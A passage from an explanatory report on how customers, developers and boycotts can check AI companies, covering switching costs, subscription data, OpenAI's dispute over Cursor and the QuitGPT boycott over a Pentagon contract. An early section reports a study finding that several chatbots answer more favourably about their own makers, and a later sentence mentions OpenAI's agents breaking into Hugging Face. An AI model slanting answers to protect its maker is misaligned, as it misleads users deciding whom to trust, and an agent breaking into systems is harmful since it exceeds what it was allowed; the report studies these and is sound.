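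Disclosure can change conduct in some settings. Allmendinger and colleagues cite research showing that injuries in US mines fell after operators had to include safety records in their financial filings. They also describe AI companies that acted after an incident, such as Snap, which added safeguards to its chatbot. They credit those changes to regulators, courts and the press rather than to financial filings.

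### Asking a chatbot about its maker

Many people now get news from chatbots, which may filter even published information before it reaches customers. A user who asks ChatGPT about a scandal at OpenAI is relying on OpenAI's own product.

In *Corporate Loyalty*, Finke and Casper (2026) tested whether AI models answer more favourably about their own makers. They gave 21 models from seven companies 206 negative news stories about those companies, using 25 forms of question. These included whether the article was right and how the user should change their dealings with the company. Other AI models rated how favourable each answer was on a five-point scale. The analysis corrected for how favourable each model was overall and how mild each story was, to isolate how much more favourably a model answered about its own maker.

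A model would score 1 if it were as favourable as possible about its maker and as harsh as possible about everyone else. The scores were 0.148 for xAI, 0.082 for DeepSeek, 0.047 for Anthropic and 0.036 for OpenAI, and all four are very unlikely to be due to chance. On the five-point scale, the gap between a model's ratings of its maker and of others is about 0.6 of a point for xAI and less than 0.2 for Anthropic and OpenAI. The study found no evidence that models from Alibaba, Meta or Google favour their makers.

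The paper prints one of the most favourable answers, in which Claude Opus 4.7 responded to a blog post by a customer who had waited more than a month for Anthropic to resolve a billing problem. Claude advised the user to keep the subscription.

The experiment could not show why this happens. A company might train for it deliberately or cause it by accident, for instance by using training documents in which employees speak well of their employer. A model might also develop the tendency without being trained to. As possible evidence of intent, Finke and Casper cite published guidance in which Anthropic asks Claude to be cautious about harming the company's reputation. That evidence is fairly weak, since the passage concerns harm from Claude's own actions, not its discussion of the news. For the four companies with a measurable bias, the newest model was the least biased, which could mean that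 the problem is shrinking or that newer models are better at recognising a test.

The bias matters for informal checks because people who ask a chatbot about its maker are often that maker's customers and may be deciding whether to stay. An answer that makes a scandal sound minor makes them less likely to blame the company. The effect on one conversation is small, and the user could not detect it from that conversation alone, but millions of people use the same model. Finke and Casper measured the answers but did not test whether they changed readers' minds. They suggest that journalists and researchers use models from more than one company, or none, for politically sensitive work. Customers can likewise ask a competitor's chatbot or read the original article.

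## How easily customers and developers can switch

A customer who objects to an AI company's bad behavior still has to decide whether leaving is worth the trouble. Someone with a $20 subscription can leave in a few minutes, but a business that has built a product on one model may need months to switch.

### What ties a user to a model

Developers write prompts, the instructions their software sends to a model, largely by trial and error. A prompt that works well on one model may get rambling or wrongly formatted answers from another, so a developer who switches models has to rewrite prompts and test everything again. The tests may need changes too, since developers often write them to catch the old model's particular mistakes.

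Agents make switching harder. An agent relies on a harness, the software that lets a model open files, run programs and check its own work, and a model that performs well in its maker's harness may do worse in someone else's. The market research firm IDC, in *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026), sees the market for coding agents moving towards tighter integration between models and harnesses.

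Large businesses may find it even harder to switch. They may have committed to spending a certain amount with a supplier, and their security staff may have approved only one. Until a competitor passes the same review, employees cannot use it for company data, however good or cheap it is.

Consumers who switch chatbots can leave behind saved conversations, files and a chatbot that has learned their preferences. Some also use products that connect to the chatbot. *Harvard finds just 2.9% of Americans pay for AI* (Lisa, 2026) describes how Google began linking Gemini to Gmail, Google Photos, YouTube and Search early in 2026. A competitor could match Gemini's answers but still lack years of the user's email.

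Many subscribers also stay because they never get round to cancelling. In *Selling Subscriptions*, Einav, Klopack and Mahoney (2025) used payment card records for subscriptions in general and found far more cancellations in months when a customer's card was replaced and the customer had to renew actively. They estimated that this inertia roughly doubles sellers' revenue. A protest against an AI company could also prompt cancellations by reminding people of a subscription they had stopped using. Some of those cancellations would have little to do with the company's conduct.

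A developer that objects to an AI company's conduct has to pay the cost of switching to act on that objection. Suppose a firm spends $20,000 a month on one model, and moving to another would take $30,000 of its engineers' time. If the new model does the same work for 10% less, the firm saves $2,000 a month and recovers the cost in 15 months. If the two models are equally good and cost the same, the firm would be spending $30,000 only because it objects to its supplier's conduct.

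### What loosens the tie

Many suppliers accept requests in the format that OpenAI's API made common. A simple program may need only a new address, key and model name to use a different model, though its prompts may still need rewriting.

Routing services make the technical part of switching even easier. OpenRouter, the leading one, gives developers a single API for hundreds of models and lets them name a fallback in case their first choice fails. It charges a 5.5% fee on the credit they buy (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025, *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*). The firm in the example would pay $1,100 a month in fees, partly to make it easier to leave its supplier.

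Open weights let a developer keep a model while changing the company that runs it. In late 2025, at least ten companies offered each of 14 open models on OpenRouter, whereas most closed models came from a single supplier. But this freedom gives developers little influence over the model's maker. A firm that runs Meta's model on another company's servers may pay Meta nothing and so have no spending to withdraw. A business that moves from Amazon's cloud to Google's but keeps using Claude has not left Anthropic.

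Multi-homing is growing among businesses, but many still rely mostly on one model. Among firms using models through Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, Demirer and colleagues found that the share using more than one in a month rose from about 25% in mid-2023 to 50% in mid-2025. Most firms with several models sent over 90% of their usage to one, which suggests they were mainly experimenting. The measure counts models rather than companies, so a firm using two OpenAI models could count as multi-homing.

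Even a second supplier that a firm rarely uses can matter in a dispute, because the firm has already opened an account, signed terms and perhaps completed a security review. If this preparation cut the cost of switching from $30,000 to $4,000, a 10% saving would cover that cost in two months, and leaving on principle would be much easier to justify to a finance department.

### What card payments show about consumers

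The best evidence on paying consumers comes from Egan, Russel and colleagues (2026), in *Competition in Generative AI*, a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper. They identified payments to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI in anonymised US credit and debit card records from the payments company Fiserv, which covered 174 million consumers and 114 billion transactions from January 2021 to April 2026. Their main analysis included only months in which a person made at least 20 transactions, so that the card was probably the person's main one. This left 82 million consumers (Nordqvist, 2026, *Paid AI customers switch providers as new models appear*).

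In April 2026, 2.9% of these consumers paid for at least one of the four companies' services; 2.4% paid OpenAI and 0.5% paid Anthropic. Nearly all of those who paid spent $30 a month or less. People earning over $200,000 a year were 1.7 times as likely to pay as those earning under $50,000.

Depending on the company, between 20% and 45% of customers were still paying a year later. Lisa contrasts this with business software companies, which retained a median of 91% of annual revenue in 2025, but notes that the figures are not directly comparable. Switching rose around major model releases. Many customers paid for several services at once, but this became less common as each service became able to do more.

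Egan and colleagues also modeled demand to estimate how attached people are to particular companies. Someone who pays for both ChatGPT and Claude might find that the two work well together, or might like AI enough to buy a lot of it. Following the same people's purchases over time helps separate these explanations. They found that people differ greatly in how much they value AI in general but have much weaker preferences between companies. Customers are also very sensitive to price and increasingly treat the services as substitutes.

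These retention rates reduce the damage a consumer protest can do. If a million typical subscribers cancelled in protest, 550,000 to 800,000 of them would have left within a year anyway. Protest cancellations are also hard to detect among ordinary ones. If subscribers left at a steady rate, annual retention of 20–45% would mean a loss of about 6–13% every month. A company with ten million subscribers would lose at least 600,000 in a normal month, and another 50,000 leaving over a scandal would barely change the total.

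The records extend two months past the Pentagon's break with Anthropic in February 2026, which prompted a campaign to leave ChatGPT. Anthropic's share of consumers grew in the months before April, but Nordqvist notes that the paper reports rapid growth in payments to Anthropic after a model release. Someone who moved from ChatGPT to Claude that spring may have wanted the new model, objected to OpenAI's conduct, or both, and card payments can't distinguish between these reasons.

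Other evidence suggests consumers switch less readily. *Three Strategic Bets on AI's Future*, a paper summarised by the University of Maryland's Smith School of Business, used app-store data on seven AI assistants from May 2023 to December 2025. Major launches tended to coincide with growth across AI assistants as a whole, and there was little sign that one leading assistant took users directly from another. Morning Consult's *Our Best Intel*, which draws on 2026 consumer surveys, concluded that "switching inertia is hardening", although Claude's active use rose four percentage points in four months.

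These findings are easier to reconcile if free users behave differently from paying ones. Free users can install a second free app without deleting the first, and no monthly bill gives them a reason to choose between the two. Card records leave out people who use only free services and people whose employer pays. The study therefore supports the narrower conclusion that most people who pay for a chatbot themselves do not stay with one company for long.

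### How developers respond to new models

Demirer and colleagues provide similar evidence for developers in an analysis that replaces an earlier one by Fradkin alone. They collected OpenRouter's published daily counts of the tokens each model processed in 2025. Tokens are short pieces of text that models read and write, and companies usually charge by the token.

Anthropic, Google and xAI each led the market on OpenRouter at some point in 2025. Anthropic peaked at 50% of usage early in the year, and Google passed 40% by the middle of the year after releasing new Gemini models. In late August, xAI gained share from both with a coding model, Grok Code Fast 1. None of the ten models that accounted for about 60% of usage in December had been released by February.

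xAI's lead did not last. By April 2026 its weekly volume had fallen by 90% from its peak, according to the investor Tunguz, who attributes the fall to competition from Chinese and American companies.

However, many of the developers who switched models stayed with the same company. When Anthropic released a new version of Claude Sonnet, its mid-priced model, it mostly took usage from older versions of Sonnet and little from other companies' models. Grok Code Fast 1 and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash grew quickly without causing an immediate drop in the use of other models. A company's share can also fall without any customers leaving, since it halves if total usage doubles while the company's own volume stays the same.

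Lower prices alone do not seem to make most developers switch either. Open models cost about 90% less than closed ones with similar benchmark scores, yet closed models still accounted for most usage. Benchmarks may miss differences that developers care about, or developers may value a familiar brand, privacy terms and customer support.

OpenRouter's users are disproportionately young companies that build apps, and they chose a service designed for switching. A bank with one approved supplier would probably switch much more slowly. But large customers do switch when the offer is good enough. In October 2026, *AI: Anthropic’s Margin, OpenAI’s Opportunity* (Parekh, 2026) relayed a report by The Information that OpenAI was using deep discounts to win business from Anthropic. The payroll software company Rippling had moved its coding work to OpenAI, and the coding platform Replit was among the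 companies offered discounts.

That report appeared in the same month as the dispute over OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers, and three months after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. The customers may have negotiated their deals earlier, and some may have worried about both events, but a discount was enough to bring them to a company under unusually heavy criticism for its conduct.

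### Cheap switching and the threat to leave

Customers' threats to leave are more believable when switching is easy. If two chatbots are almost equally good, a subscriber who cares only slightly about a company's conduct can switch and lose very little, so conduct could decide many purchases.

But customers can return just as easily. Suppose again that the hypothetical $10bn company has a 50% chance of being blamed for breaking a promise, and that the discount rate is 10%. If its product were hard to leave, blame might cost it only 2% of its profit, but the customers who left would stay away for three years. Its expected loss would be about $249m. If the product were easy to leave, blame might cost it 10% of its profit, but those customers might return after three months, when it released a better model. Its expected loss would then be about $118m, less than half as much, even though five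 times as much business would leave.

When customers can switch easily, a company can also gain more by releasing a model early, because customers will move quickly to whichever company is ahead. If sales fall whenever a competitor releases something better, managers will probably conclude that they should release sooner, which leaves less time for safety tests. Customers who leave over the company's conduct won't change that conclusion if they don't explain why they left.

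Egan and colleagues expect competition between similar models to limit what AI companies can charge, unless one company's models become much better than the rest. Consumers would benefit from lower prices, but Klein and Leffler's argument implies that thinner profits would also weaken a company's reason to keep its promises. A company with a model that nobody else could match would have more profit to protect, but its customers would have no comparable alternative.

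An informal check may therefore work best when customers can leave at a reasonable cost but do not reconsider their supplier every month. Business customers on annual contracts come closer to this than individual subscribers do.

### When the company cuts off the developer

AI companies can also stop serving a customer. Many of them sell products that compete with their customers' products, particularly in coding. Tunguz observed in 2026 that Cursor, a popular AI code editor, relied on models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, all of which had competing products.

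SpaceX, which had absorbed Elon Musk's AI company xAI in February, completed its $60bn purchase of Cursor on 14 August 2026. Two weeks later, OpenAI told SpaceX that it intended to stop supplying models to Cursor and proposed 12 November as the final day. Cursor would not receive future models, including the forthcoming Astra.

OpenAI gave its reasons in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX*. It said it could not be confident that SpaceX would follow its terms of service, because Musk's companies had broken agreements before. It said Twitter, now part of SpaceX, had broken its contract with OpenAI after Musk bought it, and that Musk had admitted under oath in 2026 that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms. OpenAI also said it had greater responsibility for how customers used a model as capable as Astra. Its contract gave it only a limited period to cancel after Cursor changed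 owners. OpenAI said it was giving the longest notice the contract allowed, and acknowledged that developers who relied on its models in Cursor would be the most affected.

Michael Truell, Cursor's chief executive, replied that his company had been one of OpenAI's first users and had trusted its platform to be "neutral infrastructure". He also said that OpenAI's models accounted for only about 5% of Cursor's user traffic, according to Channel Insider's *OpenAI to Cut Cursor Off From Its Models After SpaceX Acquisition*. Cursor already offered models from Anthropic and Google, as well as Grok 4.5, which it had helped SpaceX's AI division build. Within hours of OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic said it planned to provide more computing power for Claude in Cursor, Euronext reported.

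Developers who preferred OpenAI's models could still have used them in Cursor by connecting their own OpenAI accounts and paying standard API prices. That would have been a nuisance, but much less disruptive than losing the models.

OpenAI extended its 12 November deadline for cutting off access, and on 2 December it announced a new agreement with SpaceX. *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the editor, which SpaceX had renamed Grok Build that week, now offers the whole GPT-6 family, including Astra. OpenAI said the agreement strengthened protections around the use of its models and their outputs, and credited technical progress by both companies' teams.

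OpenAI's stated reason was about reputation, but here a supplier was judging a customer. It judged SpaceX by its owner's past conduct, and a contract that Twitter had broken years earlier still counted against SpaceX in 2026. OpenAI resumed normal supply once it had better protections, which fits this explanation. A commercial motive is also plausible. IDC argued that the withdrawal turned access to models into a competitive weapon and strengthened Codex, OpenAI's own coding product. OpenAI could have had both motives, and its decision to return does not show which mattered more. There is also little reason to credit pressure from developers, since SpaceX had accepted new protections in return for the models.

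Cursor's position also shows a drawback of multi-homing. Cursor could survive losing OpenAI because OpenAI handled so little of its traffic. But a customer that divides its spending among several suppliers is less important to each of them, so its threat to leave has less influence.

A developer that depends on one supplier is more exposed to that supplier's decisions. In mid-2025, Anthropic cut off Claude access for Windsurf, a coding assistant built on Claude, while OpenAI was in talks to buy the company. Anthropic's chief science officer said it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI. Anthropic was also expanding Claude Code, which competed with Windsurf for users.

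Later that year, Anthropic revoked OpenAI's own API access. OpenAI had connected Claude to its internal tools to compare the two companies' models on coding, writing and safety-related requests, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Yanks OpenAI’s Access to Claude Model*. OpenAI said such comparisons were standard in the industry and called the decision disappointing because Anthropic could still use OpenAI's API.

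In all three cases, the customer competed with the supplier or had an owner or prospective owner that did. None lost access for criticising a supplier's safety record. These cases therefore give an ordinary developer little reason to fear losing its account over a complaint, but a developer whose product begins to compete with its supplier's has more reason to worry.

The risk of being cut off gives such developers a strong commercial reason to keep a second supplier ready, even if they never think about AI safety. They have to maintain two sets of prompts and run their tests twice, but this work also makes it much easier to leave a company over its conduct.

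## Consumer boycotts and the campaign against ChatGPT

A boycott combines exit with voice, because many customers stop buying and publicly say what they want the company to change. Activists organised one against ChatGPT in early 2026, and it grew quickly after OpenAI signed a military agreement at the end of February. Three days later, the company announced changes to the agreement's terms.

### Lost sales and bad publicity

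Much of the evidence on how boycotts work comes from Brayden King of Northwestern University, who studies protests against companies. *The Tactical Disruptiveness of Social Movements* (King, 2011) distinguishes two ways a boycott can hurt its target. Market disruption reduces the money a company can get from customers and investors. Mediated disruption works through third parties, usually journalists, whose coverage damages the company's image.

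Most boycotts do little damage to sales. People buy out of habit, and some of those who denounce a company in public go on using its products. Others were never customers, like the animal-rights activists boycotting KFC whom King cites in *Do Boycotts Work?*, from Northwestern's Institute for Policy Research. Danye Wang, an accounting researcher at the University of Iowa, studied store visits and card payments at more than 500 firms from 2018 to 2020. Shoppers rarely changed their habits, and a company's best response may be to wait out the protest, according to *Study finds consumers usually ignore attempts to make retailers behave*, from the Tippie College of Business.

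Boycott organisers often aim to damage a company's reputation more than its revenue. When the Earth Island Institute boycotted Heinz over dolphins killed in tuna fishing, its director did not claim that the campaign would noticeably reduce the company's revenue. The aim was to make people associate Heinz, which wanted to be seen as healthy and caring, with the killing of dolphins.

Investors do react to such publicity. King's 2011 study covered 133 American boycotts of 177 firms between 1990 and 2005. The average target's share price fell by half a percent after the announcement and by 0.7% for each day of national coverage, according to the Kellogg School of Management's *Boycotts and the bottom line* (2011). Continuing coverage lowered share prices further, but an initial fall had only a marginal effect on how much coverage followed.

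A boycott of an AI company could cost it more sales than most boycotts do, because paying users switch easily and many of the people angry with OpenAI were probably already using ChatGPT. But most ChatGPT users do not pay for it. When a free user leaves, OpenAI loses a possible future subscriber and saves the cost of answering that person's questions.

### Which companies give in

In *A Political Mediation Model of Corporate Response to Social Movement Activism*, King (2008) studied why some companies concede to boycotters and others refuse, using boycotts of publicly traded companies that major American newspapers reported between 1990 and 2005. Of the 144 firms in the sample, 53 (37%) conceded, according to a summary from King's business school quoted in NewsOne's *Some Boycotts Are Effective But Not For the Reason You Think*.

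Companies were more likely to concede when a boycott received a lot of media attention, and this effect was stronger if the company's reputation had recently declined. An earlier fall in sales made no statistically significant difference. King concluded that executives see a boycott mainly as a threat to their company's reputation. Executives at a company with a strong image feel able to stick to their position, while those at a company that is already struggling want the criticism to stop.

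In a later study, King found that boycotts of companies near the top of *Fortune*'s "Most Admired" list attracted 4.4 times as much coverage as boycotts of unranked ones, and he advised admired companies to concede early. The two results are compatible because the later study concerns a company's standing and the earlier one concerns a recent change in it. A famous company whose reputation has just slipped should be especially likely to give in. OpenAI roughly fitted that description in late February 2026, when activists had already been criticising it for several weeks.

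The 37% figure probably overstates how often boycotts succeed. Newspapers ignore many small boycotts, whose targets have little reason to respond. Even among boycotts that reached the newspapers, King's 2011 study found that only about 25% won a concession. Journalists may also write more about a boycott when the company looks likely to give in, which would explain part of the link between media attention and success.

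Some concessions are also harder for a company to make than others. In 2001 Toyota faced a boycott over an advertisement showing a Black man with the company's logo in gold on his tooth. It withdrew the advertisement and announced a 35% increase in its budget for spending with minority-owned businesses. Dropping an advertisement is easier than giving up a defence contract, so a success rate based on all kinds of demands is a poor guide to how often boycotts win the harder ones.

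### Answering a boycott with good works

A company can also respond without conceding anything. In *Keeping up Appearances*, McDonnell and King (2013) studied prosocial claims, their term for public statements about a company's good works, such as disaster relief, environmental projects or support for the arts. Their sample had 221 cases drawn from 195 boycotts, each pairing a boycott with a company it targeted. For each case, they counted the company's press releases about good works in the six months before and the six months after the boycott's announcement.

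They then matched each target with a large company that faced no boycott but had a similar reputation, size and number of earlier prosocial claims. The boycotted companies issued an average of 2.42 press releases with such claims before the boycott announcement and 3.37 after it. For the matched companies, the average fell from 2.61 to about 2.4. Using statistical models that also adjust for how many other press releases a company issued, they estimate that a boycott raised the rate of prosocial claims by 54–58%.

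Each additional newspaper article about a boycott was associated with a 12% increase in the rate of claims, so five more articles would mean about 76% more claims. None of the releases issued after the start of a boycott mentioned the boycott. McDonnell and King argue that companies leave it out deliberately, because rebutting an accusation reminds people of it, while news of a donation gives them something else to read. Companies put out more releases than before, but the donations described in them were no larger.

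Companies that had made claims about their good works before a boycott tended to make more afterwards. An unranked company with no earlier claims had less than a 1% chance of making four or more after a boycott, while one with ten earlier claims had a nearly 70% chance. Admired companies that had already publicised many good works responded less, perhaps because they felt protected. The study measured what companies announced and did not test whether the announcements persuaded anyone.

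These results suggest that a visible response from a company doesn't prove a boycott worked, since the disputed conduct may not have changed. For example, an AI company under pressure over a military contract could announce free chatbots for schools. OpenAI's response in March 2026 was more direct because it addressed the disputed contract itself.

### From political donations to the Pentagon

The QuitGPT campaign against ChatGPT began before the Pentagon agreement and for different reasons. Public records showed that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife had each given $12.5 million to MAGA Inc., a political fund that supports President Trump. A loose coalition of activists responded by urging people to cancel their subscriptions, according to TechRadar's *The 'QuitGPT' movement is targeting ChatGPT with a boycott*. They also objected to federal agencies, including the immigration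 enforcement agency ICE, using tools built on OpenAI's models.

Tom's Guide's *QuitGPT is going viral* described how the campaign spread through Reddit, Instagram and its own websites in early February. At that stage it was a political protest with no obvious connection to how OpenAI tested or released its models.

On Friday 27 February, OpenAI agreed to supply models for the Pentagon's classified networks. Hours earlier, the Trump administration had turned against Anthropic over the company's limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Sam Altman had publicly supported those limits, so critics accused OpenAI of undercutting a competitor that was defending them. In *Sam Altman says OpenAI is renegotiating with the Pentagon* (Nolan, 2026), Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton School says the AI companies could have stood together but let the administration play them off against each other.

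Users reacted the next day. Sensor Tower, a firm that estimates app use, found that US uninstalls of ChatGPT's mobile app rose 295% from Friday to Saturday, according to Tech Newsday's *QuitGPT* (2026). US downloads of ChatGPT fell 13% on Saturday and a further 5% on Sunday. Claude's US downloads rose 37% on Friday and 51% on Saturday. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that one-star reviews of ChatGPT in Apple's store grew 775% on Saturday, and that Claude became the most popular iPhone app that day and the most popular on all US phones by Monday.

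OpenAI also faced pressure from its own staff. Many employees signed an open letter supporting Anthropic, and the research scientist Aidan McLaughlin wrote publicly that he did not think the deal was worth it. Altman spent part of the weekend trying to answer thousands of questions on X.

On Monday 2 March, Altman told employees in a message he later made public that OpenAI should not have rushed to announce the agreement on Friday. He said the company had been trying to calm the conflict between the government and the AI industry, but the result "just looked opportunistic and sloppy". He still defended the decision to work with the Pentagon. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that he had approached Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, to rework the contract, and that the two sides had agreed on new language but not yet signed it.

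### What the new terms changed

OpenAI published extracts from the original contract and the later additions in OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026).

| Subject | Terms published on 28 February | Changes announced on 2 March |
|---|---|---|
| General permission | All lawful purposes, subject to operational requirements and safety protocols | None |
| Surveillance of Americans | No "unconstrained monitoring" of their private information, as consistent with existing legal authorities | No intentional domestic surveillance of US persons and nationals, consistent with applicable laws |
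| Personal data bought from companies | Not mentioned | The department understands the new limit to cover deliberate tracking that uses such data |
| Intelligence work | Allowed if the handling of private information follows existing law and directives | Pentagon intelligence agencies such as the NSA will not use the services without a new agreement |
| Autonomous weapons | Models will not independently direct them where law, regulation or department policy requires human control | None |

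The line about bought data is the most substantial addition. Data brokers sell records of people's phone locations, web browsing and spending. The original terms mentioned only "private information", and Axios said that wording would have left such records available for analysis. AI makes the records more useful for surveillance because a model can search and combine far more of them than human analysts could read. Anthropic had reportedly sought a similar guarantee, and its insistence on stronger limits had helped end its talks with the Pentagon.

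Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI said the new language was significantly better on surveillance but did not cover autonomous weapons. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, said the original wording had left legitimate questions unanswered and that the update addressed them. He added, in remarks reported by TechRadar, that the world should not have to rely on trust in AI companies or intelligence agencies.

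The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), which campaigns for civil liberties online, thought the new terms still left room for surveillance. It objected to the words "intentionally" and "deliberately". When an intelligence agency monitors a foreigner abroad and collects that person's messages to an American, the government has long described the collection of the American's messages as incidental. On that view, the surveillance of the American would count as unintentional even if the agency kept the messages. The phrase "consistent with applicable laws" raises a similar problem, because the government has often read those laws as permitting practices that most people would call mass surveillance.

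The exclusion of intelligence agencies was also hard to assess because OpenAI described the department's assurance about the NSA without publishing its wording, though it did publish the two new sentences on surveillance. Katrina Mulligan, who led OpenAI's national security partnerships, said the exclusion also covered the Defense Intelligence Agency and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency. OpenAI and the Pentagon could later agree to lift the exclusion. The Intercept (2026) wrote that the company's muddled messages that week had raised more questions about how far it would go along with the government.

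To prevent its models from being used in fully autonomous weapons, OpenAI relied on running them only in the cloud, under safety systems it controlled. It argued that such a weapon would need a model running on the weapon itself. The company also said that the contract referred to laws and policies as they stood at signing, so the government could not loosen the limits by changing its own rules. Outsiders could not check how these protections worked together, because OpenAI had published only extracts of the contract, and an unpublished clause could weaken a published one. Some analysts and employees asked for independent lawyers to review the whole contract.

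### How much credit the boycott deserves

Outside criticism of some kind almost certainly led OpenAI to change the wording. The company had presented the original terms as stronger than those of any earlier classified agreement, including Anthropic's, but it reopened them within three days. Altman said he wanted to make the protection especially clear because there had been so much focus on civil liberties.

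It is much harder to credit the boycott in particular. It helped keep the story in the news, but journalists were already writing about the gap in the terms, and legal experts had identified it and told OpenAI which words to change. OpenAI's own researchers were also complaining, and a company that competes for a small number of researchers may worry more about losing ten of them than about losing tens of thousands of subscribers.

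Lost revenue is unlikely to explain the decision. A subscriber who cancels on a Saturday has usually already paid for the month, so OpenAI could have lost very little money by Monday. If consumers influenced the decision, they probably did so through publicity and fear of what might follow, as King's research would predict.

The concession also required little of either side. A Pentagon official told Axios that the added language showed the dispute "was never about 'mass surveillance' in the first place". OpenAI kept its contract, and the Pentagon could say that it had given up nothing it wanted. A refusal by the Pentagon would have been a much harder test of the pressure on OpenAI, and nobody learned how the company would have responded.

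Consumers would struggle to make OpenAI abandon military work by cancelling subscriptions. In June 2025 the company won a one-year Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI revises Pentagon contract to address surveillance concerns* (2026). To cost OpenAI $200 million in revenue, about 833,000 people would have to cancel $20 monthly subscriptions for a full year. If everyone resubscribed after three months, it would take about 3.3 million people. OpenAI may also value military work for the influence it brings, or because it expects larger contracts later, and either would raise the number of cancellations needed.

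### How many people left

Sensor Tower's 295% figure is the increase in US uninstalls of ChatGPT from the Friday to the Saturday. The jump was abnormal, since the usual daily change was about 9%, but without a starting number it doesn't show how many people removed the app. If 10,000 Americans uninstalled ChatGPT on the Friday, 39,500 did so on the Saturday. If the Friday figure was 100,000, the Saturday figure was 395,000.

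People who delete the app may still use ChatGPT in a web browser, and may still be paying for it, since deleting an app does not normally cancel a subscription. The 775% rise in one-star reviews is also reported without a starting number, and people can leave a bad review and keep using the product.

The download figures cover new or returning users. Falls of 13% and then 5% left ChatGPT's daily US downloads about 17% below Friday's level. Claude's two increases, if both compare one day with the day before, roughly doubled its downloads from Thursday's level. Some of Claude's growth on Friday probably came from publicity about Anthropic's refusal, since OpenAI reached its agreement only late in the sequence of events. People may therefore have been rewarding Anthropic as much as punishing OpenAI.

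The campaign's own totals combine several kinds of action. In February, TechRadar reported that more than 17,000 people had signed pledges on the campaign's website saying they had cancelled or would cancel. Also before the Pentagon agreement, Tom's Guide reported that 700,000 people had committed to the boycott. The difference is far too large for both figures to measure the same thing.

By 2 March, QuitGPT claimed that more than 1.5 million people had taken action. Farrant (2026) explained that this included cancelling a subscription, sharing a boycott message on social media or signing up on the website. The claim soon grew to 2.5 million, a figure that FOX 4 News' *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal* described in similar terms. MediaPost's *#QuitGPT Is A Real Protest* instead reported that 1.5 million of the 2.5 million had cancelled paid subscriptions.

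The campaign's description of its method does not support such a precise division. TechRounder's *QuitGPT Is Turning OpenAI Into A Trust Referendum and ChatGPT Cancellation* traced the 2.5 million to a banner on the website, where the campaign called it an estimate based on signatures, social media shares and app usage data. Such an estimate might count someone several times if they signed the pledge, shared three posts and deleted the app, and miss someone who quietly cancelled. The site later raised its total to four million on the same basis, according to Tom's Guide's *A growing youth movement wants people to delete ChatGPT*.

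OpenAI's possible loss of revenue therefore ranges from about $4 million a year, if only the 17,000 early signatories each cancelled a $20 monthly subscription, to $360 million a year, if 1.5 million people did. The larger sum is about 0.7% of the $50 billion in annualised revenue that Mills reported later in 2026, though it would have been a larger share in March, when the company's revenue was smaller. Card payments suggest that more than half of typical subscribers would have left within a year anyway, so the lasting loss would be smaller.

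Even the campaign's largest claims are small relative to ChatGPT's audience, which FOX 4 News put at more than 900 million weekly users. If all 2.5 million people had stopped using ChatGPT, it would have lost less than 0.3% of those users. The share could have been much higher among American subscribers, whose departure would cost OpenAI the most.

### Whether the effect lasted

ChatGPT kept growing after the boycott and passed one billion monthly users. That milestone is less informative than it sounds, because a monthly total counts everyone who visits at least once in the month and so is never smaller than a weekly total. A service with 900 million weekly users may already have had more than a billion monthly users. But growth on any measure is hard to reconcile with a continuing mass departure.

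A product can grow and still lose customers to a boycott if it would otherwise have grown faster, so the fairest comparison is with ChatGPT's trend before the Pentagon agreement. Its share of chatbot use was already falling. Suppose the share fell from 60% to 57% in the three months before the agreement and to 54% in the three months after. The decline would have continued at the same rate, so the boycott would have had no visible lasting effect.

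Even if the decline had sped up, two other changes could have explained it. Anthropic released strong new models in the same months, and Google was putting Gemini into products that people already used. Data from several countries would help separate the effects of these changes from those of the boycott. The new models were available in many countries at once, while the Pentagon story was mainly American, so a larger drop in the United States would suggest that the boycott had an effect.

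The clearest effect on consumers was Claude's increased visibility. MediaPost, citing CNBC, reported that the app ranked 131st in Apple's store at the end of January, a month before it reached first place. Many people who had known only ChatGPT learned that a competitor existed and that it had refused a government demand. An app's ranking depends heavily on recent downloads, so Claude could lose first place without losing the users it had gained. Some of them presumably stayed because they liked the product, whatever their reason for trying it.

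Business customers showed fewer signs of lasting resentment. By October, OpenAI was reportedly using discounts to win coding work away from Anthropic, which had gained the most from the protest.

OpenAI kept the agreement to work on classified networks, and the contract still gave general permission for all lawful purposes. The amendment did not address the campaign's original complaints about Brockman's donations and immigration authorities' use of OpenAI's models. Some people who cared mainly about surveillance may have accepted the new terms and gone back to ChatGPT, but those who had joined the campaign in early February had no new reason to return.

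### A boycott with no approved rival

In September 2026 Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the AI industry, called for a boycott of all generative AI. QuitGPT had encouraged people to use other chatbots. Marcus's boycott is more demanding because it rules those out too.

Suppose ChatGPT is worth $50 a month to a subscriber, Claude is worth $48, and each costs $20. Switching from ChatGPT to Claude costs that person $2 a month in lost value, while giving up both costs $30. Far more people will switch than give up both, and those who depend on AI for their jobs may have no real choice but to keep using it. Someone whose employer provides a chatbot, or whose email program has one built in, would also find it hard to avoid AI completely.

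A boycott of one company gives its competitors a reason to help. Anthropic gained customers from QuitGPT, and any competitor that expects a similar gain has an incentive to behave better and advertise it. When a boycott targets the whole industry, no AI company gains from its success. A company that improved its conduct would still be boycotted, unless the organisers promised to exempt companies that met certain conditions.

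Publicity is also harder to direct at a whole industry. King found that the most successful boycotts typically concentrate coverage on a single well-known company. A journalist could ask Altman about one contract and expect an answer, and Altman could change the contract. No chief executive can concede on behalf of every generative AI company, so a general boycott puts less pressure on each one to respond. A campaign against the industry might do better to target legislators, who can make rules for every company.

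A general boycott does have one advantage over switching when competing firms share a fault, as Hirschman's argument implies. Anthropic also supplied AI for national security work before its dispute with the Pentagon, so a person who opposed all military use of AI gained little by moving from ChatGPT to Claude. People who stop buying from every AI company reduce the whole industry's revenue, and they are less likely to start buying again when a competitor releases a new model.

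## Developer protests against changed platform rules

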